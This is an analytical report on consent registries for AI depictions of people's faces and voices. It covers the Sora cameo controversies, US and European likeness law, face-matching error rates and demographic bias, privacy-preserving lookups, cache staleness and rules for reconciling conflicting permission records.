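This arrangement avoided several difficulties of a third-party registry. OpenAI held the permission record, the reference recording and the model, so it didn't have to decide whether to query an outside registry or what to do if that registry's server failed. Users picked a cameo by its account, so it was clear which person they meant even if others had the same name. A withdrawal of permission could take effect at once, but it could not affect videos that people had already downloaded and posted elsewhere.

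Most of the problems involved people who had never made a cameo. OpenAI's policy was to block depictions of living public figures who had not opted in, but this depended on the software recognizing them, and the filter let some through. The actor Bryan Cranston's face and voice appeared in videos without his agreement. On 20 October 2025, Cranston, OpenAI and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA issued a joint statement in which OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards.

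OpenAI at first allowed depictions of dead "historical figures" by default, and some users made degrading videos of Martin Luther King Jr. Zelda Williams asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her late father, Robin Williams. In mid-October, OpenAI paused depictions of King at his estate's request and offered the representatives of other recently deceased figures a way to opt out. A dead person cannot record a cameo, so any permission has to come from an heir or estate, and OpenAI's verification by live recording could not establish who the heir or estate was.

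Cameo, a company that sells personal video messages from celebrities, sued over the feature's name, and OpenAI renamed it "characters" after a court order in November. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing the app. People's settings had applied only inside Sora, so anyone who had limited the use of their face there had to set those limits again on the next service. A registry outside any one product avoids this if the next service checks it.

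### Identifiers, marketplaces and a rival standard

HAND ID serves people who want to license their likeness, such as athletes who sell endorsements. The company HAND (Human and Digital) launched it in 2024, and RightsTech reports that ISO recognized it as an international technical standard in 2025. It assigns a digital object identifier, a permanent code like those publishers give to journal articles, and links it to a registry of real people, their likenesses and animated characters. A service could use the code to identify which of two Marta Ellerys a contract refers to. The service would still need a permission to accompany the code, and someone would still have to connect the code to the face in an uploaded picture.

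Commercial marketplaces can obtain that permission one project at a time. The speech company ElevenLabs opened its Iconic Marketplace in November 2025 to license famous voices, including Michael Caine's. A company requests a voice for a particular project, and the rights holder decides whether to allow it. This largely avoids the problem of consenting to unforeseen uses. But someone has to spend time reviewing each request, which is reasonable for an advertising campaign but impractical for an app where millions of people make clips for fun.

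Authentic Interactions (2026), a San Francisco company, announced a second standard for likeness, the Digital Likeness Directive, in July 2026, a month after Blanchett's registry opened. It too describes its standard as open and as giving people control over AI recreations. Venable counts at least five competing protocols for AI permissions in general and warns that they could fragment the field. If Ellery records a refusal under one likeness standard and a service checks only the other, the service will find no record for her.

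### What the law requires

A company that puts Ellery in a face cream ad without asking her may be breaking the law even if she hasn't registered anywhere. In the United States, the right to control commercial use of one's identity comes from state law and is called the right of publicity. *Explaining right of publicity* (Rijo, 2026) cites a count of 35 states that recognized it as of 2020. The main state rules differ in what they cover.

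| Law | Date | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| New York Civil Rights Law, sections 50 and 51 | 1903 | Advertisers need written consent to use a living person's name, picture or voice |
| California Civil Code, section 3344 | 1971 | Bars knowing use of a person's likeness in advertising or products without consent; damages of at least $750, plus profits |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | In force July 2024 | Covers simulated voices, and tools whose primary purpose is unauthorized replicas |
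| California AB 2602 | Signed September 2024 | Voids vague clauses that let a replica replace a performer's work, if the performer had no lawyer or union |
| California AB 1836 | Signed September 2024 | Extends the rights of the dead to digital replicas; damages of at least $10,000 |

For advertising, New York and California already have something like default deny. Ellery's record would mainly let the service check her wishes quickly and give her dated proof of them. A green record may not satisfy New York's requirement for written consent, since it is not addressed to anyone in particular and mentions no product.

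Under the California rule on contracts, a registry could record a permission that is not legally valid. For example, a studio might have an actor without a lawyer or union sign a sweeping replica clause and set the registry to "allowed". A court might find the clause void, but the registry would keep returning "allowed" until somebody changed it.

Union contracts add further conditions. Rijo reports that SAG-AFTRA's 2025 agreement for commercials requires producers to get a performer's written consent and give 48 hours' notice before making or using a digital replica of the performer. If the replica replaces in-person work, the performer receives one and a half times the usual session fee. If the agreement covers the face cream ad, a service would have to account for the notice and the fee as well as the permission.

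Publicity law also protects more than names and faces. Ford once hired one of Bette Midler's backup singers to imitate her in a car commercial, and a jury awarded Midler $400,000. The appeals court that ruled for Midler later let the game-show host Vanna White sue Samsung over an ad showing a robot in a blonde wig next to a letter board. If a user types "a robot in a blonde wig turning over letters" without naming anyone or uploading a picture, a service would probably not query the registry, even though the resulting ad could infringe someone's rights.

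Protection after death depends on the state. Rijo lists 20 years in Virginia, 70 in California, 100 in Oklahoma and potentially no limit in Tennessee. A registry that holds records for the dead would have to show which state's term applies and when it ends.

The United States has no federal right of publicity. The NO FAKES Act would create one for voice and visual likeness, with a procedure for removing unauthorized replicas and protection from liability for platforms that comply. Its sponsors reintroduced it in April 2025 and revised it in May 2026, but Congress had not passed it as of June 2026, according to Venable. New York's synthetic-performer rule does not protect Ellery either, because it covers only invented people.

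Denmark's government proposed in 2025 to put likeness into copyright law. The draft would let people object to realistic digital imitations of their face or voice, with protection lasting until 50 years after death. Britain has no general right in one's own image, and celebrities there usually have to argue that an ad misled the public into believing they had endorsed a product. TechRadar's *Actors assemble to demand 'urgent' AI deepfake action* reports that Kate Winslet, Ian McKellen and Blanchett signed an open letter in November 2026 calling for "personality rights", so Blanchett evidently does not regard a voluntary registry as a substitute for legislation.

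### Ignoring a recorded refusal

A registry without legal force could still matter in court. Venable argues that if the NO FAKES Act passes, an AI company's failure to check the registry, or to honor what it finds there, may be evidence of knowing disregard for a person's rights. A company that does check could use its queries to show that it took reasonable care.

A service that ignores a record after querying it leaves very different evidence from one that never queries it. Suppose a video service queries the registry, receives "prohibited" for Ellery and makes the ad anyway. Its logs then show that it knew about the prohibition. This could help her even without a new federal law, because liability under California's statute already depends on knowing use. Newman (2026) reports that the registry would keep timestamped records of consent and later uses, which could serve as evidence for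 regulators and people challenging a use. The registry can document consent by itself, but it can record uses only when services query it or report to it.

If the service never connected to the registry, it has no log of a refusal, and it broke no rule by staying out of a voluntary scheme. Ellery's lawyer would have to argue that it deliberately avoided learning of her refusal. American courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but they generally require proof that the defendant believed the fact was very likely true and took active steps to avoid confirming it. Declining to join one of several registries is far from enough to prove this. The argument would be stronger if most of the industry queried the registry, or if Ellery had written to the service about her record.

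While queries are voluntary, the argument may even discourage companies from making them. Checking the registry creates evidence of every refusal a company mishandles, so a cautious lawyer might advise against connecting at all. A law could reverse this by protecting companies from liability only if they query the registry. Without such a law, as Venable points out, the standard gives nobody a separate right to sue. Ellery can sue over the use of her face, but not over a company's failure to check the registry.

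### News, satire and other lawful uses

People can record a refusal for any use of their likeness, including uses the law doesn't let them control. New York's statute covers only advertising and trade. California's section 3344 exempts news, public affairs, sports broadcasts and political campaigns. The version of the NO FAKES Act introduced in 2025 excludes news, documentaries, commentary, satire and parody, and Denmark's proposal also allows for parody and satire. RightsTech lists the conflict with criticism and parody among the standing objections to a federal likeness right.

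However, news is not always exempt. In 1977 the US Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that the First Amendment did not protect a television station that broadcast the entire 15-second human cannonball act Hugo Zacchini was paid to perform.

None of the three settings accounts for uses that are lawful without permission. Suppose a comedian asks for a satirical clip of a senator running away from a budget vote, and the senator's record is set to "prohibited". A service that follows the record will refuse, which is legal because American law does not oblige a private company to generate anything. But if all the large services did the same, politicians could stop most AI satire of themselves by setting their records to "prohibited".

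The usual error counts would not show that a service blocks lawful satire. Because the senator has not permitted the clip, allowing it counts as a false allow, and blocking it does not count as a false block. A service that refused all satire would therefore get a perfect score on both measures. An evaluation of permission checks needs a separate count of the lawful uses that the service blocked.

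The registry should probably just report that the senator refuses and leave the service to decide separately whether to go ahead without consent. The log entry would then be "no consent, allowed as satire", which gives the senator a specific decision to contest without implying that anyone agreed.

The service would have little evidence for that decision. A user can type "parody" whether or not it's true, just as the cosmetics company can type "internal test", and the legal exceptions often depend on how a clip is presented and where it appears. The clip of the senator on the small horse is fairly safe because few viewers would mistake it for real footage. A realistic clip of the same senator accepting a bribe could pass for news if somebody cropped out the caption. A service might allow the first with a visible label burned into the picture and send the second to a human reviewer, whatever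 the user calls it.

Refusing AI likenesses restricts news reporting less than satire, because journalists can usually show real footage of the person. Documentary makers have more difficulty when they want to reconstruct an event that nobody filmed. The subject may have strong reasons to refuse permission, particularly if the film is about something they did wrong.

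## Matching a request to the right person

A registry returns the permission set in whichever record the query reaches. Suppose a pottery teacher is also called Marta Ellery and has set her record to "allowed" because nobody ever asks to depict her. If the service's query reaches the teacher's record, the service receives a valid permission from the wrong woman, and the actor appears in the face cream ad without her consent. This can happen even if both women keep their records accurate.

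### Names, descriptions, photographs and voices

A full name is easy to look up, but many people may share it. Hutiri and colleagues have the software label Grimes as an artist, but an occupation would not distinguish two actors called Marta Ellery. The service could show the user the websites attached to both records and ask which person they mean, although the user has a reason to pick whichever record is marked "allowed". Whichever record the user picks, an image model given only the name will tend to draw the more famous actor, whose face appeared with that name most often in the training data. The service therefore needs to compare the finished picture with the person in the chosen record before releasing it.

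A language model can turn a description such as "the lead from that hospital show" into a name for the user to confirm. Hutiri and colleagues similarly suggest steering users from generic requests toward specific ones. But a user who wants to avoid the check can answer that they had nobody in mind. The image model may still draw Ellery from the description, so in this case the system also needs to check the output.

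An uploaded photograph often comes with a face but no name. The service can search the registry for that face before it generates anything. If the user asks to change the face ("make her look like the surgeon from that show"), the output may depict somebody else, so the service has to check again.

Voice samples work the same way, but imitators complicate the matching. The backup singer who imitated Bette Midler for Ford could have uploaded her own voice and consented to its use. A system that matched the recording to Midler would have misidentified the singer, but Ford did need Midler's permission.

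Finally, the marketing team may ask for "a woman in her forties" and get a woman who looks like Ellery. Only a check of the output, after the permission check, can catch the resemblance, and by then the service has already paid for the generation. A face search of the output would still miss the robot in a blonde wig that led to Vanna White's lawsuit.

### Verification and search

If the service already has a candidate, it can use one-to-one verification, which compares two samples to decide whether they come from the same person. Without a candidate, it needs one-to-many search, which looks for a match among everyone enrolled. In both cases the software computes a similarity score and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones.

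Search is harder because each additional enrolled person adds another chance of a wrong match. Let *N* be the number of enrolled faces and *f* the false match rate, the chance that the software matches two different people in one comparison. If the person in the photograph is not enrolled, the expected number of false matches per search is *N* × *f*. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of no false matches is (1 − *f*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*.

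With *f* at one in a million, the results are:

| Enrolled faces | Expected false matches per search | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 12,000,000 | 12 | Over 99.99% |

A service that checks 100,000 photographs of unregistered people a day against a registry of 10,000 faces would get a false match for about 1,000 of them. With a million faces in the registry, it would get a false match for about 63,000. The chance of a false match in a single comparison, *f*, would have to fall to about one in a billion for a search of a million faces to have only a one in a thousand chance of a false match.

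NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives the same formula but notes that it does not fit every algorithm. Some algorithms adjust each score based on the rest of the gallery (the set of enrolled faces), or search an index instead of comparing the photograph with every entry. For some, the false alarm rate stays roughly constant as the gallery grows. The table is therefore a guide to systems that run *N* separate comparisons, and operators of a registry that uses any other method would have to measure its error rate themselves.

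### When the wrong record says yes or no

Suppose a user requests an ad based on a photograph of a nurse who has never registered, and the search returns a stranger's record. If that record says "allowed", the service generates the ad. This is a false allow, but the log records it as a permitted use. Default deny, which is meant to protect unregistered people, applies only when the search finds no record.

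If a request is falsely matched to a stranger whose record is marked "prohibited", the service refuses it. Under default deny, the service would have refused anyway, but the refusal is now logged under the wrong person. Under default allow, the false match blocks a request that would otherwise have gone ahead.

A large registry will often return several records, so the service also needs a rule for combining them. Suppose a registry holds a million records, one in five marked "allowed" and the rest "prohibited", and *f* is still one in a million. If a single "allowed" match is enough, the nurse faces an 18% chance of a false allow. Requiring every matching record to say "allowed" cuts this to 8%, but it would also block about 55% of requests involving registered people who have agreed, because a stranger's refusal would override their own permission. Using only the closest match would help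 those people, since their own record should normally score highest, but it would not help the nurse, who has no record.

Adding a name avoids most chance matches. If the user names Ellery as the person in the photograph, the service compares it only with her template, and the odds of a chance match return to one in a million. If a user uploads Ellery's photograph but names the pottery teacher, the comparison will fail unless the two women look very alike.

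### How accurate face search is now

The best current software is far better than the 63% figure might suggest. In *Face Recognition*, a talk on NIST's tests, Grother (2026) describes enrolling his own 2004 portrait alongside photographs of 12 million other people. Ten algorithms searched for him using earlier and later photographs, and ranked him first with a high score even when he was in shadow or fully in profile. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a vendor, reports coming first in NIST's mugshot searches, including one against 12 million identities. It also reports making over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry in a test with visa and border photographs.

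These results depend on where the tester sets the threshold. In one-to-one tests at a false match rate of one in a million, an algorithm ranked 112th of more than 350 missed 1.08% of genuine pairs of border photographs, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. For search, ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that NEC's software missed 0.15% of enrolled people at a setting where only one search in a thousand for an unenrolled person wrongly returned a match. A registry could choose a similar setting. Misses would then matter most under default allow, because a request goes through if the system fails to find Ellery's refusal.

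Grother says that face search "will succeed 100% of the time", but only if the algorithm is recent and among the best, the person is enrolled, the reference photograph is not too old, and the search image is of reasonable quality and free of manipulation. A generation service will often have to search with manipulated images, because its users upload filtered selfies and AI portraits, and everything it produces is synthetic. Results on NIST's mugshots and visa photographs are therefore a poor guide to how well a service could check its own output.

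Old reference photographs are a particular problem for child actors. In a gallery of 1.6 million people, one 2024 algorithm failed to recognize 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys ten years after they enrolled as young teenagers. Very small pictures can cause false matches. Grother shows a 32-by-24-pixel face scoring high against a different person, so a service should reject thumbnails before it searches. Identical twins are hard to tell apart at any resolution. About 0.7% of Americans have an identical twin, and a twin who chooses "allowed" may in effect be deciding for both.

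Error rates also differ widely between groups of people. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* notes that false match rates vary by sex, age and region of birth even with good photographs, and that having too few examples of a group in the training data can be a cause. In one set of comparisons, an algorithm had an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000. It falsely matched pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35 about once in 16,000 comparisons, but pairs of Nigerian women over 65 about once in 72.

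Search can magnify such differences. In its demographic search test, NIST searched a gallery of 727,975 border photographs using 858,098 visa-style photographs. It set the threshold so that 0.2% of searches for East European women who were not in the gallery returned a stranger. One algorithm's rate for East Asian women was about 200 times higher, which would mean a false match in roughly 40% of searches. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women, so the choice of software matters a great deal.

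The false match rate also depends on who is in the gallery. False matches between people in different NIST groups were generally at least ten times rarer than those within a group, and East Asian women were the largest group in the gallery. A registry that enrolls mostly white film actors would therefore produce few false matches for Nigerian women at first, and more as Nigerian actors joined. NIST advises setting the threshold for the group with the most false alarms. Since a system normally has one threshold, this causes more misses for everyone else.

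Human review can catch some of the mistakes, but not all. Police can also review face matches, yet the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to false ones. In one case, police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, although footage showed that the suspect was not. Grother rates software far above people at comparing strangers' faces, while people may do better with faces they know well. A reviewer would therefore be more useful for deciding whether a picture shows a famous actor than whether it shows an unknown nurse.

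### Voice matching

There is less evidence on identifying people by voice. Grother's overview of NIST's benchmarks includes one-to-many search for faces, irises, fingerprints and tattoos, but only a one-to-one test for voice. Background music, a poor phone line or a clip of only a few seconds can make a speaker harder to identify.

False matches add up with voices as they do with faces. If we assume that software confuses two voices once in a thousand comparisons, searching 10,000 enrolled voices would return ten strangers on average. Until someone tests voice search at that scale, a service would do better to ask the user whose voice it is and verify the answer. This doesn't protect a singer whose name the user deliberately withholds.

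### What a searchable registry reveals

A registry that looks people up only by name can store just text. Matching photographs or recordings requires biometric templates, such as face descriptors or their equivalent for voices. Awan and Collomosse warn that a leaked face template could allow tracking across platforms and help someone impersonate the person whose face it describes.

The queries can also reveal private information. If a studio's video service sends forty queries about Ellery in a week, the registry's operator can guess that she is being considered for a part. People who never registered also lose some privacy. To determine that the nurse has no record, the service must send her face template to an organization she may never have heard of.

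For names, hashed-prefix lookup can hide part of the query from the registry with little computation. Services that check for leaked passwords already use this method. A hash function turns each name into a fixed-length code that looks random. The generation service sends only the first few characters of the code, the registry returns every record whose code starts with them, and the generation service selects the matching one. With a million records and a prefix of four hexadecimal characters (65,536 combinations), each reply contains about 15 records on average.

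The operator can't be sure which of the 15 records the service needed, but it can make a good guess if one belongs to a film star and the others to private citizens. The service also receives 14 records it doesn't need. A different spelling, such as "Martha Ellery", produces an unrelated code. The method doesn't work for faces, because two photographs of the same person almost never produce identical templates.

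Private set intersection hides more. It lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. In one common version:

1. The service scrambles the name with a secret key and sends the result to the registry.
2. The registry scrambles it again with its own key and sends it back.
3. The service removes its own layer of scrambling, leaving only the registry's.
4. It compares the result with a copy of the registry's list, on which every name carries that same layer.

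The operator never sees the name, but it does learn which service is querying, when and how often. The service cannot read the other names on the list, but a dishonest one can try name after name to find out who has registered, so the registry has to limit queries. Finding Ellery on the list doesn't reveal her terms. If the service then requested her record openly, it would reveal the name it had just hidden, so the registry would have to supply terms that only a successful match can unlock. Standard versions of this method need exact matches, and versions that tolerate the small differences between two photographs of a face take much more computation.

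Awan and Collomosse's zero-knowledge proof suits faces better because it accepts templates that are close but not identical. It hides Ellery's registered template from the service, but whoever produces the proof sees both that template and the one from the uploaded picture. Awan and Collomosse acknowledge that repeated queries can gradually expose a hidden value such as a location, but they consider this attack less practical for faces because a template contains so many numbers.

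A valid proof that two faces are close can still identify the wrong person. Awan and Collomosse tested five face models on 6,000 pairs of photographs, setting each model to the threshold where false matches and misses were equally common. The error rate ranged from 1.18% for FaceNet to 10.22% for AdaFace, perhaps partly because the researchers skipped an alignment step that such models often rely on. At FaceNet's rate, a search of 10,000 enrolled faces would return about 118 strangers, each with a valid proof. A stricter threshold would return fewer strangers and barely increase computing time, but it would miss more genuine matches.

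The published face-matching procedure also checks only that the prover knows some template close enough to the one from the picture, so anyone can pass by copying the picture's own template. To show that the hidden template is the one Ellery registered, the proof must also tie it to a commitment, a sealed value fixed when she enrolled. Awan and Collomosse include a commitment in their general definition but not in their steps for comparing faces, so a registry would need to add one before relying on the proofs.

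*BioBind* (2026) describes a zero-knowledge system for biometric authentication that still exposes some information. The enrollment station processes people's raw images, and the design relies on the station to erase them afterwards. The user's computer has access to the new template because it runs the proof. In public mode, outsiders can link every use of the same credential, while a second mode hides the identifiers that make this possible. A likeness registry built on similar proofs would also have to be trusted at enrollment.

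If queries were hidden from the operator, it couldn't tell who a query was about, so it couldn't send Ellery the query reports that Hutiri and colleagues want rights holders to receive. Services could instead notify her after generating something with her likeness, but she wouldn't hear about the requests they refused.

To match names alone, a service could download the whole registry every night and search its own copy. The registry's operator would learn nothing about individual requests, but every participating service would hold the full list, and if Ellery withdrew a permission at noon, those copies would still list it until the next download.

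## Outdated, missing and contradictory permissions

A service that checks a nightly copy of the registry can identify the right person, find their genuine record and still rely on a permission they have since withdrawn. It will find no record for many other people, and two genuine records that disagree for a few. The evidence on these faults comes from calculation and from rules for access control, websites and health records, not from live permission checks.

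### How long a withdrawn permission survives

After its first query about Ellery, a service can cache the registry's reply and reuse it until the cached copy expires. This saves a query for each later request, but the service won't detect any change to her permissions until the copy expires.

Suppose the service receives *r* requests per hour that Ellery's old record permits, and keeps each answer for *T* hours. If she withdraws permission just after the service stores an answer, the service will rely on it for almost *T* more hours and make about *rT* clips without her permission. If she withdraws just before the answer expires, the service will make almost none. She is equally likely to withdraw at any point in between, so the average is half the maximum, or *rT*/2.

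A popular actor might attract 40 such requests an hour. If she withdraws permission, a 24-hour cache would allow an average of 480 unauthorized generations and a maximum of about 960. A five-minute cache would cut the average to under 2 and the maximum to about 3. Crawlers may also keep a robots.txt file for 24 hours, according to *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026).

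The formula overstates the risk for people users rarely request, because the service usually has no stored answer about them. With one request a month and a 24-hour cache, it holds an answer only about 3% of the time. For famous people the formula may understate the risk, since they are likely to withdraw permission when something goes wrong. If a scandal brings in 400 requests an hour just as Ellery withdraws, the average rises to 4,800.

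Copies of copies add further delay. If Ellery's agency downloads her record once a day, and a video service downloads the agency's copy once a day, her withdrawal takes 24 hours on average to reach the service and 48 at most. At 40 requests an hour, the average delay allows 960 unauthorized generations. Hospitals have the same problem, since they may send a patient's consent to other institutions with the rest of the file. *Scalable Consent Management*, a 2026 draft guide from the health data standards body HL7, has every copy of a consent identify the system that created the original. A hospital several steps away can then check with that system, and a video service could do the same with a likeness record.

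### What fresher answers cost

HL7 lists several ways to keep a consent current. A system can fetch it again at intervals, subscribe to notices of changes, or retrieve it at the moment of each decision. For Ellery, at 40 requests an hour, the options compare as follows (the query counts for caches are upper limits):

| Method | Queries per day | Average unauthorized generations | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
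| 24-hour cache | 1 | 480 | 960 |
| One-hour cache | 24 | 20 | 40 |
| Five-minute cache | 288 | Under 2 | About 3 |
| Notice that arrives after 10 seconds | 0 | About 0.1 | No limit if the notice gets lost |
| Fresh query for every request | 960 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last row apply only at the moment of the check. If a video takes three minutes to generate, Ellery can withdraw permission after the check but before the video is finished. At 40 requests an hour, about two videos are in progress at any moment, so this gap matters as much as a five-minute cache does. A second check just before release closes most of this gap. Fresh queries also reveal every request to the registry's operator, and they fail whenever the registry is down.

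Notices are fast and use few resources. The technical part of the guide requires consent servers to offer subscriptions so that other systems don't have to keep checking for changes, though HL7 concedes that a system with no relationship to the server may be unable to subscribe. The registry would also have to keep track of which services hold whose records. A service that missed a notice would rely on the old record indefinitely, so it makes sense to combine notices with an expiry time. With a six-hour limit, a lost notice would lead to at most about 240 unauthorized generations.

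A service can also store a decision for too long. In IHE's *Privacy Consent on FHIR (PCF)*, another design for health data, an authorization server takes consent into account when issuing an access token, which the client presents at a separate enforcement point. A video service with this structure could check a current record but issue a token that lasts a day, so the decision could become as outdated as one held in a 24-hour cache.

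A service could reuse a stored refusal for a day before checking the registry again, but a stored permission for only five minutes. An outdated refusal delays a use that Ellery now allows, while an outdated permission puts her in an ad she has rejected.

Expiry dates also suit permissions better than refusals. The end date is stored in the record, so even an old copy shows when a permission has lapsed. Google Cloud's *Creating and updating user consents* describes a consent service that accepts an expiry date or period for each consent, as well as a default for the whole store. A one-year default would end permissions that nobody maintains. If depiction is allowed by default, an expired refusal becomes a permission, so refusals should last until the subject removes them.

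Some records become outdated even though nobody has withdrawn permission. Hutiri and colleagues point out that rights can lapse, or pass to someone else by sale or after a death. Ellery may also change agents while the old agent's password still works. Caching records for less time doesn't help, because each refresh fetches the same outdated record.

### Clips made before the withdrawal

Suppose the cosmetics company makes its clip in March with valid permission and buys advertising space until the end of May, but Ellery withdraws her permission in April. She may only want the service to stop making new clips, or she may also want the company to stop running the old one. She may also want the service to delete any voice model or face template it built from her recordings. These demands impose very different burdens, and a record that only changes to "withdrawn" doesn't show which she is making.

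A withdrawal of permission is easiest to enforce if it applies only to later requests. Ren's revocation test covers only requests that arrive after the withdrawal. Under Illyes and Thomson's draft, a website's new preferences likewise apply to a page only after a crawler has fetched the updated robots.txt file and then fetched the page again. OpenAI's Sora went further by letting people delete existing videos of themselves, but only on its own platform.

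Ellery's contract with the company will often settle whether the ad may keep running. The record could include one date after which nobody may generate anything new and another by which existing ads must stop. If the company asks in May for a shorter cut or a Spanish voice-over, the service should treat that as a new generation and refuse it. Otherwise the company could keep making new clips from an old one for years.

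However, Ellery had already refused permission for any clips that the service made after the withdrawal but before its cache expired. The service can find these clips by comparing the time each was made with the time of the withdrawal. It can then delete the copies it hosts and notify users who downloaded their own.

This requires both the registry and the service to keep old records. HL7 forbids consent systems from deleting a revoked consent, which stays on file as inactive. It also discourages editing a consent in place, because that erases what the patient agreed to before, and requires an audit entry whenever a system consults a consent, even if the system denies access. With similar logs, Ellery could separate the March clip from the 480 clips that came too late, and the cosmetics company could prove it had permission in March.

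### When there is no record

A missing record reveals little about what the person wants. The Human Consent Foundation intends its registry for everyone, not just public figures, but at launch a teacher outside the United States and the European Union could not have registered even if she had heard of it.

A typing error can have the same effect as stating no preference. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) proposes short codes that let websites allow or refuse uses such as AI training. The code for a refusal is the letter n. If the website's owner puts the n in quotation marks, software has to treat the preference as unknown.

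Keller and Thomson keep "unknown" as a separate answer and take no position on what the default should be. A draft semantics for ODRL from W3C, the web standards body, similarly allows a setting for how an evaluator treats actions that a policy neither permits nor prohibits. Whoever runs the software has to choose the default, and the best one depends on which people are missing from the registry.

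Default allow is most dangerous for private people. For example, if a man uploads a photograph of his former girlfriend and the service finds no permission record for her, it makes the video. Default deny stops him, but it also stops a daughter who wants a birthday video of her mother and a user who wants a video of himself.

An empty reply is slightly more informative for a film star, whose agency has probably heard of the registry, but it still isn't permission to show the star in a face cream ad. The main drawback of default deny for public figures is that it blocks news and satire, which a service needs to assess separately anyway.

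Because the dead cannot register, default deny would block even a classroom video of Cleopatra if applied literally. Default allow led to the degrading videos of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora. The date of death helps a service decide, but heirs' rights also depend on the state. By Rijo's figures, the heirs of an actor who died 30 years ago may have rights in California and none in Virginia. A service could apply default deny to anyone who died within the past century and default allow to everyone who died earlier. That rule would be too strict for Virginia and possibly too loose for Tennessee, which may set no time limit on these rights, but it would be practical to apply.

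People who have never heard of the registry have the strongest claim to default deny, since default allow would leave them unprotected for not filling in a form they didn't know about. ICO's *Consent*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, similarly requires a positive opt-in and rules out pre-ticked boxes and other forms of default consent. It also notes that organizations often don't need consent, because data protection law gives them other grounds for using personal data. The guidance therefore doesn't make default allow unlawful in itself, but a service could not describe a missing record as consent.

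### Asking the person

A service that finds no record can also ask for verification. Let *p* be the chance that the person would agree, *b* the benefit of a permitted use, *h* the harm of an unpermitted one, and *c* the cost of asking. On average:

- refusing is worth 0;
- allowing is worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*h*;
- asking is worth *pb* − *c*, if the service gets a truthful answer.

Asking is therefore better than refusing if *c* is less than *pb*, and better than allowing if *c* is less than (1 − *p*)*h*.

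Suppose a face cream ad with an unregistered actor would be worth $20,000 if she agreed and would do $50,000 of harm if she didn't, and the chance that she agrees is 10%. Refusing gives up $2,000 on average, and allowing causes $45,000 of expected harm. If emailing her agent costs $100 of somebody's time, the service should do it. For a joke clip worth $1 to the user, with an even chance of agreement, refusing gives up only 50 cents on average, so the service shouldn't spend $5 to ask and has to use its default. Most of the harm falls on the subject, so a company that counts only its own costs will set *h* too low and lean towards allowing by default.

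The service also has to ask the subject directly, because a user who is asked whether the subject agrees can just type "yes". For the birthday video, it could give the daughter a link to send to her mother, who opens it and agrees on camera. Her agreement should cover only that video. If she doesn't reply within a few days, the service should refuse. It should also limit how often one user can ask about the same person, because a stalker could use the requests to contact someone who has blocked him.

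### Two records that disagree

In June 2026 Ellery sets her own record to prohibit all advertising. Her former agency runs a separate registry, which allows cosmetics advertising in Europe until the end of 2027 under a contract she signed in 2024. In September the agency uploads its whole catalog again, which gives every entry a new date. Ellery and her ex-husband each own half of a company that manages her endorsements, and he has registered a requirement that he approve every ad. The cosmetics company now wants to run its face cream ad in France.

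These claims conflict because everyone claims control over the same thing, the use of Ellery's face in advertising. Claims over different rights wouldn't conflict. If the ad used a photographer's portrait of Ellery, for example, the company would need permission from both the photographer and Ellery. A service could apply any of several rules to resolve the conflict.

If refusals win, the service blocks the ad. Keller and Thomson choose this rule for AI preferences when nothing else settles a conflict, though their draft doesn't yet have their working group's consensus. The rule doesn't require knowing who wrote each record, which helps on the web, where software often can't tell whose preference it has found. But Illyes and Thomson note that when two ordinary robots.txt rules for the same path conflict over crawling, the permissive one applies. Software could therefore resolve conflicts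 in a single file in opposite ways for crawling and for AI use.

Letting refusals override permissions gives the wrong result if the 2024 contract is still in force, because Ellery has then sold the right to use her face in these ads and can't take it back by changing a setting. Keller and Thomson accept that a contract permitting a use will probably override a machine-readable refusal. The rule also lets anyone who can write a record veto a use. If Ellery agrees to appear in a charity campaign, her ex-husband can block her appearance by registering a refusal.

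If the service follows the newest record, it allows the ad, because the agency uploaded its record in September and Ellery refused in June. But the contract behind that upload is two years old. Going by the date of signature would fix this case, though a later statement doesn't always cancel an earlier binding one. W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2* has a safer version of the rule, which lets a policy name its replacement and requires software to treat the old policy as void and follow the link. The registry would have to let only a record's author replace it, or the agency could void Ellery's refusal.

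Following the most specific record would also allow the ad, since "cosmetics advertising in Europe" is narrower than "all advertising". This often matches what people intend, as when Ellery bans advertising in general but makes an exception for one brand. In robots.txt, the rule with the longest matching path applies, so a website can refuse AI training everywhere except in one folder. That works because one operator writes all the rules and the folders are nested. When rival claimants file records, any of them can override the others by writing a narrower entry. Purposes also often overlap without either containing the other, as "cosmetics in Europe" and "video ads on Instagram" do, and then the rule can't determine which record applies.

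A service could instead rank the claimants, with Ellery above her agency and her ex-husband, and block the ad. XACML supports ranking with a rule called first-applicable, which checks policies in order and stops at the first one that returns a decision. Health systems also rank authority. In HL7's guide, the system first checks whether the jurisdiction's policies make a disclosure depend on the patient's consent, and only then consults the consent itself.

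Ranking is the most sensible of these rules in principle, because it depends on who has the right to decide. But a fixed order will often be wrong. If Ellery transferred her endorsement rights to the jointly owned company, the company should come first for advertising, but Ellery should still come first for a documentary. After her death, her estate would take her place for some uses. The service can also miss a valid objection if it stops at the first answer. If Ellery had said yes, it would never have reached her ex-husband's demand.

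Two of these rules block the ad and two allow it, but the answer depends on whether the 2024 contract is still in force, which none of them checks. The registry could store evidence of that. Google Cloud's service keeps proof of a consent, such as an image of a signature, separately from the consent itself. A likeness registry could require similar proof for every permission given by someone other than the subject.

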